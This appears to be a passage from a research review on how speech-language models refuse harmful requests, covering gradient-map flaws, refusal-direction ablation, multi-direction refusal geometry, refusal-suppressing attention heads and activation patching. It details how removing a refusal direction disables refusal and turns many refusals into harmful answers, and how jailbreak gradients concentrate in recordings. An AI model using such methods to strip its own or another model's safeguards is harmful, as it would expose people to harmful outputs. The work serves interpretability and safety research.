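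Smoothing works well against the ripple. The usual method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ripple's average slope shrinks by a factor of $e^{-m^2\sigma^2/2}$. For $\sigma = 0.0001$ in the example above, that factor is $e^{-50}$, or practically zero. But smoothing doesn't help with saturation unless the noise is large enough to reach beyond the flat region. It doesn't help with the moving zero point either, because Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages.

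Real networks may not contain ripples like these, but networks of similar accuracy can still have gradients of very different quality. Srinivas and Fleuret trained several versions of one image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The ordinary version classified 78.0 percent of test images correctly. A second version, trained so that its gradients would better reflect how real images are distributed, reached 72.2 percent, and a third, trained to do the reverse, reached 74.9 percent. They judged each version's gradient maps by blanking out the lowest-ranked pixels and measuring how much accuracy remained. The second version's maps were much better than the third's, although the third was the more accurate classifier. The second version's gradients were even a better guide to the ordinary network than that network's own gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that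 input gradients carry information about what the data look like, which is not the same as how the classifier tells classes apart. This is another reason why a map of speech might peak in the same places whatever the output.

Gradients with respect to a model's weights can change even when its outputs do not. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows this for attention heads, the units that move information between tokens in a transformer. A head compares tokens by multiplying two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves every output the same, but makes the query gradients ten times smaller and the key gradients ten times larger. Kim proves that such rescalings can put the heads in any order of gradient size. In 66 audits of text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and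 after rescaling was one in three. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, Kim removed the 22 heads with the lowest gradient scores from each of two equivalent copies of a sentiment classifier. The two sets of removed heads differed by only four, but one copy was then 94.84 percent accurate and the other 50.92 percent, about as good as guessing.

Kim says that gradients with respect to the input are unaffected because they depend only on the function the model computes. The problem therefore does not affect a gradient map of a waveform, though it may affect gradient estimates of internal components. *GradSafe* is partly protected because it compares only the directions of weight gradients, and multiplying a whole slice of weights by one number leaves that slice's cosine similarity unchanged. The problem can arise without tampering, since common compression tools already rescale weights in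 this way.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what anyone can infer about a model from an attribution, meaning a set of scores for its input features. Say a user wants to know whether raising one feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and must decide from the scores alone. Call the first possibility the null hypothesis. The user's specificity is the chance of accepting the null when it is true, and the sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false, each taken for the worst-case model. A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both. The main theorem is that

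$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

for every method that is complete and linear, so the user can't be guaranteed to do any better than the coin. Linearity here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, another widely used method.

An example with one feature shows how this can happen. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness forces the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose one model is $f(x) = x$, and another rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then falls through 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling. Both get a score of 1, but a slightly larger $x$ raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The general proof similarly leaves the model unchanged near the input and changes it closer to the baseline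 to give the score any chosen value. Neural networks of any reasonable size are flexible enough for this.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the plain gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is perfectly reliable for detecting whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. The main question is how small the change must be. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better than the ones in the proof.

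Their experiments are less encouraging. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied single features by up to 10 percent of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the result. On simple tabular data, the plain gradient could do better than integrated gradients and SHAP. On images, every method, including the plain gradient, did about as well as random guessing. The image result may not carry over to gradient maps of speech, because the features in those tests were single pixels, while an audio token covers hundreds of readings.

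Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about the model, then running it many times to find the answer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility for much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together. This could help with a function like $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where the pair has an effect that neither member has alone. In speech, whole words or phrases would be natural groups.

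### Tests on language models

Most of the evidence comes from old image classifiers, but Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attributions in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, they kept the 20 percent of tokens that a map ranked highest, deleted the rest, and measured how well the model's prediction survived. They then did the same with 50 random token sets of the same size. A map's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats, so an uninformative map should score about 50 percent.

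Across four English tasks, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method scored below 50 percent. In the paper's figures, 14 of those 18 were among the 28 combinations that used gradients, and four were among the 28 that used attention weights. The gradient results were poor but very uneven. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 29.5 percent for GPT-2 and 97.2 percent for Llama 3.1. When gradient maps failed, they tended to peak on function words near the start of a sentence. In a film review that called a movie gorgeous and seductive, the gradient map highlighted "a" and "movie". Hu and colleagues' method showed much the same pattern on plain requests.

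How well a map scores can also depend on the test. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the experiment but replaced the unselected tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them. For one model's attention map, the win rate fell from 86.4 to 42.6 percent.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in another common test, and correcting it makes the gradient look better. The test blanks out words at random, with probabilities set by their attribution scores, so a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text. On a set of film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words per review and got a better result (0.132) than the plain gradient (0.087), which kept about 21. Huang and Chan then made every method keep the same expected number of words, and the plain gradient beat random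 scores at choosing words that preserve the model's output on both main models (0.467 to 0.365 and 0.500 to 0.427). When they removed the high-scoring words instead, to see how much the output changed, the gradient did better than random scores on one model (0.878 to 0.779) and slightly worse on the other (0.490 to 0.499).

Even in the test of preserving the output, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept at least half of the words, which is a problem for anyone who wants a map to single out a few words. None of these tasks involves refusal or speech, and the results vary too much to predict how well a gradient map of refusal would do.

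### Why quiet sounds get steep slopes

Stretching the input changes the plain gradient, although shifting it does not. For example, the slope with respect to a length is 100 times smaller when the length is measured in centimetres instead of metres. A gradient map shows only each audio token's share of the total, so stretching every token by the same factor leaves the map unchanged. But the first step of a speech model in effect stretches different tokens by different factors, which does change the map.

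The encoder receives the logarithm of the sound's power in each frequency band. Let $P_f(x)$ be the power in band $f$ for a short stretch of waveform $x$, and let $L_f = \log_{10} P_f$. Multiplying the stretch by $a$ multiplies the power by $a^2$, which only adds a constant to $L_f$:

$$L_f(ax) = L_f(x) + 2\log_{10} a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial L_f}{\partial x_i}(ax) = \frac{1}{a}\,\frac{\partial L_f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

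If the rest of the model is equally sensitive to the spectrogram at both volumes, each slope of the margin with respect to the waveform is divided by $a$, and the squared gradient by $a^2$. Gradient energy is therefore inversely proportional to power. A stretch that is 20 decibels quieter has a tenth of the amplitude and a hundredth of the power, so it gets 100 times the gradient energy. This happens because a fixed change to the waveform is a much larger fraction of a quiet sound than of a loud one.

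The effect on a map could be large. If ten audio tokens matter equally to the rest of the model but one is 20 decibels quieter than the others, the quiet token's share of the map is 100/109, or 92 percent. Differences of that size are common in ordinary speech, where a weak consonant such as "f" can be 20 decibels or more below a stressed vowel. If a researcher computes gradients at the waveform, a concentrated jailbreak gradient may partly reflect loudness.

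Whisper's published front end fits the derivation. *On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations for "In-the-Wild" Cross-Task Downstream Speech Applications* (2023) describes both the logarithm and the overlapping windows. Because the windows overlap, the factor of 100 is exact only well inside a quiet stretch, away from louder sound. According to the documentation for Whisper's *log mel spectrogram* function, the software next sets a floor 80 decibels below the recording's maximum, raises any lower value to it, adds 4 and divides by 4. The addition and division affect every token equally, so they cancel in the map. The floor still affects the map, because small changes to sound below it don't change the spectrogram and the slope there is zero. A pause with faint background hiss could therefore get a very large share of the map, while the same pause in digital silence would get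 none.

The floor also moves with the loudest value in the recording. If the software differentiates through the step that sets the floor, the gradients of all the values set to the floor add up at the loudest point. When a model pads a three-second request to 30 seconds, that sum could include about 345,600 values from the added silence.

All of this is inferred from the formula, not measured. The assumption of equal sensitivity could easily be wrong, since an encoder trained on noisy recordings may have learned to respond less to faint sounds. That would weaken the effect, but there is no reason to expect it to cancel the effect exactly.

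One remedy is to take the gradient at the spectrogram instead of the waveform, which leaves out the logarithm and therefore the factor of one over power. Jin and colleagues took their gradients there, so their ranking of frequency bands doesn't have this problem. In such a map, a change of one decibel counts as equally large everywhere, even in sounds too faint for a person to hear.

Another is gradient times input. For a quiet stretch the slope is $1/a$ times as steep and the reading is $a$ times as large, so the two factors cancel. Integrated gradients gains from the same multiplication. It matters how one combines the products within a token, however. Adding them up with their signs gives

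$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i} = \frac{2}{\ln 10} \sum_f \frac{\partial G}{\partial L_f},$$

which is just the effect of turning up the volume of that stretch. It says very little about whether a different word there would change the refusal. Squaring each product before adding avoids this and still removes the loudness factor.

Gradient times input also makes more sense on the waveform, where zero means silence, than on the spectrogram, where Whisper's scaling arbitrarily puts zero at a power of $10^{-4}$. If the loudest value has a power of 1, the scaled spectrogram runs from −1 at the floor to 1 at the top. A sound 40 decibels below the maximum would then score zero however large its gradient, and silence would have as much weight as the loudest sound. Kindermans and colleagues found the same problem in images.

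A researcher can control for loudness without a new formula by comparing each peak with equally quiet stretches of the same recording. If the end of "lock" stands out no more than an equally faint sound in "how do I", loudness is enough to explain the peak. Dividing the map by one for another task, such as translation, also controls for loudness, because loudness multiplies a token's gradient energy by the same factor in both maps and so cancels out.

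## What happens when a refusal direction is removed from a speech model

Correcting a gradient map for loudness makes it a better measure of sensitivity, but the map still can't show what a refusal depends on inside the network. That requires ablation, and researchers studying refusal usually ablate a direction.

### The refusal direction in text models

The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless written requests and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the last few positions of the prompt. For each layer and position, they averaged the vectors in each group and took the difference of means as a candidate direction. They tested the candidates on another 32 requests of each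 kind and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and caused it when added, with little other change in behaviour.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose two refused requests have activations (4, 5) and (2, 3), and two answered requests have (1, 3) and (1, 5). The averages are (3, 4) and (1, 4), and their difference is (2, 0). Scaled to length 1, that gives the direction $r = (1, 0)$. Directional ablation then subtracts from each vector $x$ its part along $r$:

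$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r.$$

If the refusal direction is the first coordinate, ablating it turns the vector (3, 4) into (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues stop there, while Foo and Lee also restore the original length, which gives (0, 5). Both methods set the first coordinate to 0, but answered requests have a 1 there. Ablation therefore erases the difference between refused and answered requests along this direction without making a refused request look like a typical answered one, and it may move both groups to values the model rarely produces.

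Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction at every layer and position, so no later layer could write it back. The models then refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

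The researchers describe their paper as an "existence proof". They picked the direction because it worked, so they showed that one direction can be enough to control refusal, but other directions may control it too. They also don't know whether the direction represents "harm", "danger" or something with no simple name.

### The test on speech

Foo and Lee used the same method to compare the speech front end with the text model behind it. They took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from three public text benchmarks and paired each one with a harmless question about the same subject. For example, they might pair a request for malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. A synthetic voice read all 1,176 prompts.

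They fitted a separate direction at each place they tested. In the backbone, they used the last position of the prompt. The projector has no such position, so there they averaged over all the audio tokens in a recording. They then ablated each direction only where it was fitted, which allows a comparison between layers.

A direction fitted and tested on the same prompts might reflect quirks of those prompts. Foo and Lee therefore set aside four whole categories (drugs, cybercrime, biological and chemical harm, and fraud), fitted the directions on the rest, and tested them on the 238 pairs they had set aside. They also ran a version that held out one category at a time. These are the changes in the refusal margin for Qwen2.5-Omni:

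| Place of ablation | Four categories held out | One category held out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 | −0.005 |
| Projector, 16 directions | −0.14 | – |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | −3.29 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 | −7.53 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 | – |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | −4.96 |

Ablating the refusal direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, so a refusal opener became slightly less likely than a compliance opener. The effect spans many layers. It is largest between layers 15 and 18 and is still about half its maximum at layer 26 of 28.

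Removing directions at the projector had a tiny effect, but when Foo and Lee replaced the audio encoder's whole output with zeros, in a test on 16 recordings, the margin fell by 4.7. Information that matters for refusal clearly passes through the projector, and removing the directions they tried there does not remove it. This isn't very surprising, because the tokens around "lock" and "neighbour's" in the lock question presumably hold information about different words, and there may be no common direction for harm until the backbone has combined the words. Foo and Lee say that their test could have missed a distributed, position-specific or nonlinear mechanism in the audio pathway.

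The projector result is also compatible with a jailbreak gradient concentrated at certain moments in a recording. A gradient map compares those moments with the rest of the recording, but this test removed the same direction from every moment, so it didn't compare them.

If the 16 recordings in the zeroing experiment started near the average margin of 6.85, the margin was still about 2 when the model received no sound, which means odds of roughly eight to one for a refusal opener. A positive margin therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is refusing a harmful request, since the silent input contained none. A refusal opener such as "I'm" could also begin "I'm sorry, I didn't catch that."

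### Putting the direction back

A large drop in the margin could mean that the ablation damaged the model in some general way. To check this, Foo and Lee recorded each prompt's coordinate along the layer-16 direction, ablated the direction, and added the coordinate back. In the two-dimensional example, (3, 4) becomes (0, 5) and then (3, 5), which is close to the original but not identical. If $G$ is the refusal margin, the recovery is

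$$\frac{G_{\text{restored}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}.$$

One number per prompt was enough to undo 95% of the effect on average, compared with 0% for a random direction, so general damage is not a good explanation for the fall. Adding the direction to harmless recordings, in an amount equal to the average difference between the groups, raised their margin by 7.24.

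None of this shows which token positions matter. Foo and Lee fitted the direction at the last position but ablated and restored it at every position, including the audio tokens. The backbone might use the direction only at the last position, or already at the tokens where the alarming words occur.

### From text to speech and back

If the backbone learned to refuse from text, a direction fitted on written requests should also work on spoken ones. Foo and Lee gave the same prompts to Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone as text, fitted a direction at layer 16, and ablated it while the model processed speech. This had 0.99 times the effect of ablating the direction fitted on speech. Transfer from speech to text was weaker. Ablating the speech-fitted direction while the model processed text had 0.73 times the effect of ablating the text-fitted one.

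The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76. If the margin depended only on the speech-fitted direction, ablating the text-fitted one would remove about 58 percent of the relevant coordinate ($0.76^2$), and a linear model would lose a similar share of the effect. The measured 0.99 suggests that the margin depends on something the two directions share, or on something the text-fitted direction captures better.

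This is the best evidence so far that refusal of speech uses what the backbone learned from text. It is not conclusive, because every recording was a word-for-word reading of a written prompt, so the model may build something like an internal transcript and then treat the request as text. Foo and Lee tested whether shared wording alone explained the transfer by fitting the direction on 541 pairs and applying it to paraphrased recordings of 47 other requests. The effect was 75% as large as with the original wording of the same requests. Exact wording therefore can't be the whole explanation, but an internal transcript still could be, since the model could transcribe a paraphrase too.

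The other reason comes from models that take images. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) strengthened a refusal direction fitted on text in three such models. At most layers, the models then refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. At one layer of Gemma 3, however, the model refused 96.4 percent of the safe images. Both safe and unsafe images had a large component along the refusal direction, and subtracting the average activation for randomly coloured images largely fixed the problem. If speech has a similar offset, ablating a direction fitted on text would remove the offset along with anything related to harm, and the figure of 0.99 would overstate how well the two directions match.

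The speech was also all synthetic. The contrast between layer 16 and the projector appeared again with three more synthetic voices, but Foo and Lee did not test human recordings, which can include hesitations, accents and background noise.

### How much of the effect is about harm?

The harmful prompts were natural requests, but the harmless ones came from a fixed set of templates, so the difference of means between the two groups mixes harm with sentence form. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction using more natural harmless prompts from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. Its magnitude was then below the threshold of 3.55 they had set for including a layer in the main band. The effect at layer 8 shrank to −0.03, so the middle of the network still mattered far more than the early part.

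Sentence form could explain the drop, but so could the choice of harmless prompts. XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately written to look unsafe, so subtracting their average removes what they share with harmful requests, which may include much of what makes a request sound dangerous. If so, the original effect depended more on how alarming the request sounded than on whether answering it would do harm.

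Ablating random directions changed Qwen2.5-Omni's margin by no more than 0.02 at any place, but this is a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average less than 0.1 percent of a vector's squared length, so ablating it removes almost nothing. Small models can still be sensitive to it. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating random directions raised the rate at which Qwen3 1.7B failed to refuse from 0.22 to 0.45, while the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B versions did not change.

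Foo and Lee's stricter control was a direction fitted between two groups of harmless prompts. Across eight such splits, ablating the direction changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. The original effect of 7.10 is much larger than that maximum. The effect of 1.79 with natural prompts is almost four times the control's average but slightly below its maximum. Foo and Lee call this control ambiguous under the rule they set beforehand. Because a model may also represent harmfulness and refusal separately, they call the direction "refusal-linked" and do not treat it as a measure of harmfulness.

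### Why layer 8 hardly matters

Harmful and harmless recordings are easy to tell apart at layer 8. Foo and Lee scored each recording by its coordinate along the local direction. At every backbone layer where they intervened, a randomly chosen harmful recording had at least a 99.7 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The templates probably made the recordings easier to separate. A researcher who relied on a probe would have no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 8, but ablating the direction at layer 8 had about one seventieth of the effect it had at layer 16.

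The simplest explanation is that later layers write most of the signal. Suppose the refusal direction is the same in every layer, and that the layers up to 8 write 1 unit along it and layers 9 to 16 write 9. Ablating at layer 8 removes 1 unit but the later layers still write their 9, while ablating at layer 16 removes all 10. Ablating after layer 16 could have less effect because by then the model has used part of the signal to raise the logits of words such as "I'm".

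Another explanation is self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for what is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter language model recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair as the gap between what a component contributes directly and what the model loses without it. If an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3.

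Self-repair is usually partial and varies widely from prompt to prompt. Sometimes it overshoots, and the model does better without the component. It doesn't always require another component to take over. Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30 percent of self-repair comes from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a component often shortens the residual stream vector, and normalization then enlarges everything that is left, much as (0, 4) is stretched to (0, 5).

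There is evidence of self-repair in refusal specifically. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports refusal-related features in two text models that stayed inactive until the researchers suppressed earlier ones.

Foo and Lee looked for signs that later layers normally repair the loss of any one early direction by ablating the directions of layers 8 to 15 together. The margin fell by 6.01, or 85 percent of the effect of ablating layer 16 alone in the same run. This result is consistent with repair, but layer 15 has a large effect by itself and could account for all of it. Ablating layers 8 to 13 together would be a better test, because it leaves out the layers that already matter on their own.

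A third possibility is that the next layer erases some of what a probe detects at layer 8. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of seven model families, even without any ablation. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers was about −0.2, and the cancelling was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. The affected models include Llama 3.1 8B, and two of the speech models that Foo and Lee tested use Llama 3.1 backbones, so the same cancelling could occur in them.

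Single-layer ablation can't separate these explanations, so Foo and Lee claim only to have located where refusal depends on the direction, not where it is computed. In the example with 10 units, the biggest effect comes at layer 16 even if every layer from 9 to 16 contributes equally. The peak marks where the accumulated signal is easiest to remove, and the layers that produced it may be much earlier.

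### Same shift, different answers

Foo and Lee found much the same pattern in four other speech models. The figures below show each model's refusal rate and average margin before ablation, the effect of ablating its tested backbone layer, and the share of its refusals that ablation turned into harmful answers. An automatic classifier judged the answers.

| Model | Refusal rate (%) | Margin before | Layer and change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers (%) |
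|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 | 6.85 | 16: −7.10 | 75 |
| Voxtral Mini | 60 | 4.08 | 18: −5.56 | 49 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 | 2.97 | 20: −4.22 | 24 |
| Ultravox | 83 | 13.12 | 20: −7.69 | 10 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87 | 8.18 | 20: −6.03 | 0 |

In every model, removing the refusal direction had a far larger effect in the backbone than at the interface between the audio part and the backbone. Removing it at the interface changed the margin by −0.004 in Voxtral, +0.40 in Ultravox and −0.07 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. The DeSTA2.5-Audio figure is weak evidence because that model also receives a written transcript, which bypasses the tested interface. The Audio Flamingo 3 result is not comparable with the others because Foo and Lee fitted and tested the direction on the same 41 prompts, which were the ones the model refused. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral also refused too few harmful requests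 to pass the safety check that Foo and Lee had set in advance.

The share of refusals that turned into harmful answers (last column) ranged from 75 percent to none in four of the models, although ablation moved the margin by 5.6 to 7.7 in all four. Most of this variation may come from differences in the starting margin. Subtracting the change from the starting margin leaves −0.25 for Qwen2.5-Omni and −1.48 for Voxtral, but 5.43 for Ultravox and 2.15 for DeSTA2.5-Audio, so the last two would still be likely to begin with a refusal. These results are rough because Foo and Lee took the starting margins and the changes from separate runs.

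The starting point can't fully explain how often a model changes its answer, since Voxtral ends up with a lower margin than Qwen2.5-Omni but changes its answer less often. A compliant first word can also be followed by a refusal or a harmless answer.

The table also suggests that a speech model's refusal depends on more than its text model. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 have the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 backbone, but one refused every harmful request and the other refused 68 percent. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio both use Llama 3.1, and their starting margins differ by almost 5. The audio training or the way the audio reaches the backbone must change how strongly the model refuses.

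### More than one direction

Ablating a single direction at layer 16 brought Qwen2.5-Omni's margin to about zero, but work on text models suggests that refusal isn't confined to a single line in activation space.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent instead of a difference of means to find directions that increase refusal when added and reduce it when removed, with little effect on harmless requests. In all the models they tested, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with non-negative weights.

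Ablating one direction can affect another even if the two are perpendicular. Removing the first coordinate of (3, 4) leaves the second at 4, but later layers process both coordinates together, so the second may change in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction weakened another that was perpendicular to it. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the other's strength unchanged throughout the network. They found several directions that met this standard and still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together had a larger effect, as one would expect if they belonged to different mechanisms. However, the researchers trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

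Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared different kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime, to give professional advice, or to answer a question with missing information. They fitted directions for 11 sets of prompts. Most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different. Adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The style of the refusal varied with the direction added, from a legal disclaimer to a brief expression of confusion.

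Joad and colleagues ablated refusal directions one at a time from three models and measured how many refusals of a shared set of harmful prompts disappeared. Removing a direction fitted on a single set of prompts eliminated less than 25 percent of refusals in 27 of 33 cases. Removing a direction fitted on a mixture of all 11 sets eliminated 69.5 to 87.1 percent. They conclude that different kinds of refusal have a large common core, but also some features specific to each kind.

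This may help explain why Foo and Lee's direction worked so well on unseen categories. They fitted it on ten or more categories of harm at once, so it is also a mixture, and a mixture can capture what the categories have in common even if individual categories also rely on other directions. A direction fitted only on requests about fraud, for example, might have little effect on requests about drugs.

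Some of that common core may be unrelated to harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared safety refusals with refusals that arise because the model doesn't know the answer. The study used 213 matched sets of prompts. Within a set, one prompt might ask about a real and sensitive target and another about something fictional. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Differences between the two kinds appeared mainly in the later layers.

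This overlap matters more in a speech model than in a text model because speech models also commonly fail to answer when they can't recognize the words. If "I can't help with that" and "I couldn't hear that" share a direction, a change in the sound could raise the refusal margin just by making the recording less clear, which would look like a change in how the model assesses the request.

Training may be responsible for much of this overlap. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to the part of the training signal that comes from the first word of each refusal. Refusals were concentrated in fewer directions when their openings were more repetitive. Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals have very repetitive openings. All 300 refusals that Foo and Lee examined began with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began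 with "I".

If Labunets's finding carries over, the layer-16 direction may have more to do with starting a sentence in a certain way than with judging a request. The refusal margin would be especially sensitive to such a direction because it measures only the first word. This doesn't make the ablation results wrong, and most of Qwen2.5-Omni's written answers also changed. But it suggests that the direction acts close to the output, after the model has interpreted the request.

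### Attention heads that suppress refusal

A direction can collect contributions from many parts of the network. Ablating attention heads can show which parts contribute. (Researchers have ablated individual neurons as well.)

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from the activations of text models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They applied the probe at each step of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. These models seemed to detect that the request was harmful, but they still answered it.

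To find the cause, Yin and colleagues fed each head's output at those last tokens into the probe separately. Most heads had little effect, but a small number, mostly in the deeper layers, shifted the probe's output strongly away from refusal. Ablating the 3 percent of heads with the largest shifts brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent. Two of the models had started at about 31 and 32 percent on one benchmark. The researchers note that self-repair limits what ablation can show, and that removing a head may also affect unrelated abilities, since one activation can serve several purposes.

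Ablation increased refusal here but reduced it in Foo and Lee's experiments. Refusal in these models is a balance between components that favour it and components that oppose it. A speech model with a low refusal margin might therefore lack the components that favour refusal, or it might have them along with heads that cancel them out. The margin after ablating one direction isn't enough to tell which. For speech models that reason before they answer, the margin would also have to be measured after the reasoning, because the first word of the output is not the first word of the reply.

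Identifying the attention heads that write most strongly to the refusal direction Foo and Lee removed could show which parts of the recording supply it. In the text model Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that write most strongly to the refusal direction at the last position, and found that they normally attend to the words of the request. In a speech model, the equivalent heads would have to draw on audio tokens, either directly or through positions that have already gathered information from them.

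## What activation patching shows about speech models

Ablation showed that refusal of a spoken request depends on the middle and later layers of the backbone, but not how information from the recording reaches those layers. Activation patching suits that question better because it copies activations from one run of a model into another, one place at a time. Most patching work on speech models has traced simple facts about a recording, such as the speaker's gender or tone of voice. The main study that involves refusal used patching as a defence, and its results are easy to misread as showing where refusal happens in the model.

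### Three runs and a recovery rate

Patching compares a clean run, a corrupted run that lacks the information of interest, and a patched run, which is the corrupted run with some of the clean activations copied in. If $P$ is the probability of the right answer, the recovery rate used by Chen and colleagues is

$$\text{RR} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

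For the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.80 (clean), 0.20 (corrupted) and 0.65 (patched), the rate is 0.75. A rate of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a negative rate means it pushed the model further from the answer.

Recovery rates for different places need not add up to 1. The function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ again gives an example, with a clean input of (1, 1) and a corrupted input of (0, 0). Restoring either input alone brings the output from 0 back to 1, so each has a recovery rate of 1. In the reverse test, which copies corrupted values into the clean run, overwriting either input alone with 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither seems to matter. Restoring an activation can therefore show that it is enough to bring an answer back, but not that the model needs it.

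### When the audio reaches the answer

Chen and colleagues tested five models from three families: two versions of DeSTA, two of Qwen's audio models, and Voxtral. Each model received a recording and a written question about an animal sound or the speaker's emotion, gender or language. The prompt ended with the start of an answer, such as "The speaker's gender is", so that the next token had to be the answer. The corrupted input was silence, which kept the number of audio tokens the same. The researchers dropped any case where the model was wrong with the real recording or right with silence.

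They first restored every text position at one layer and left the audio tokens as they were in the silent run. The model could therefore recover the answer only if information from the recording had already moved into the text positions by that layer. In DeSTA, recovery rose gradually and mostly levelled off after layer 15. In the Qwen models, it stayed near zero through the early layers and then rose sharply somewhere between layers 18 and 31. Voxtral reached its maximum much earlier than the others on attributes such as emotion and gender. Models built from similar parts can therefore combine audio and text at very different depths.

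Chen and colleagues then restored one text position at a time. Recovery was highest at the last position in every model. Restoring the words that listed the possible answers, such as "male, female", also had an effect in the middle layers, though smaller than at the last position. Chen and colleagues suggest that these words prompt the model to retrieve the matching information from the audio.

After the final layer, a model uses only the last position to compute its next token, so restoring that position then must give a recovery rate of 1, whatever the task. The layer at which recovery begins at the last position and the effects at other positions are more informative.

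None of these tasks involved refusal, which could matter a lot. Almost any half-second of speech reveals the speaker's gender, whereas the lock question is objectionable because of a combination of words spread over three seconds. The tasks also included a written question that specified what to listen for, while a spoken request is itself the question and is followed by only a few fixed tokens. A model might retrieve a speaker's gender in late layers and still combine the words of a request in early ones. The late rise in Qwen may not be related to the peak that Foo and Lee found at layers 15 to 18, because they studied a newer Qwen model and a different behaviour.

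### When a patch does nothing, or the wrong thing

Peng and Nuchged copied activations between paired recordings that differed mainly in tone of voice. Each recording served as the other's corrupted version, in place of silence. They patched only the last position, at a late layer (layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni), and measured the change in the log-odds of the two possible answers.

All 36 average shifts, across four models and three collections of recordings, went in the predicted direction. In Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, copying activations from an angry recording into a neutral one raised the log-odds of "angry" by 3.37, and the reverse patch lowered them by 3.38. However, the patch replaced the last position with only two layers left to run, which is close to replacing the answer itself.

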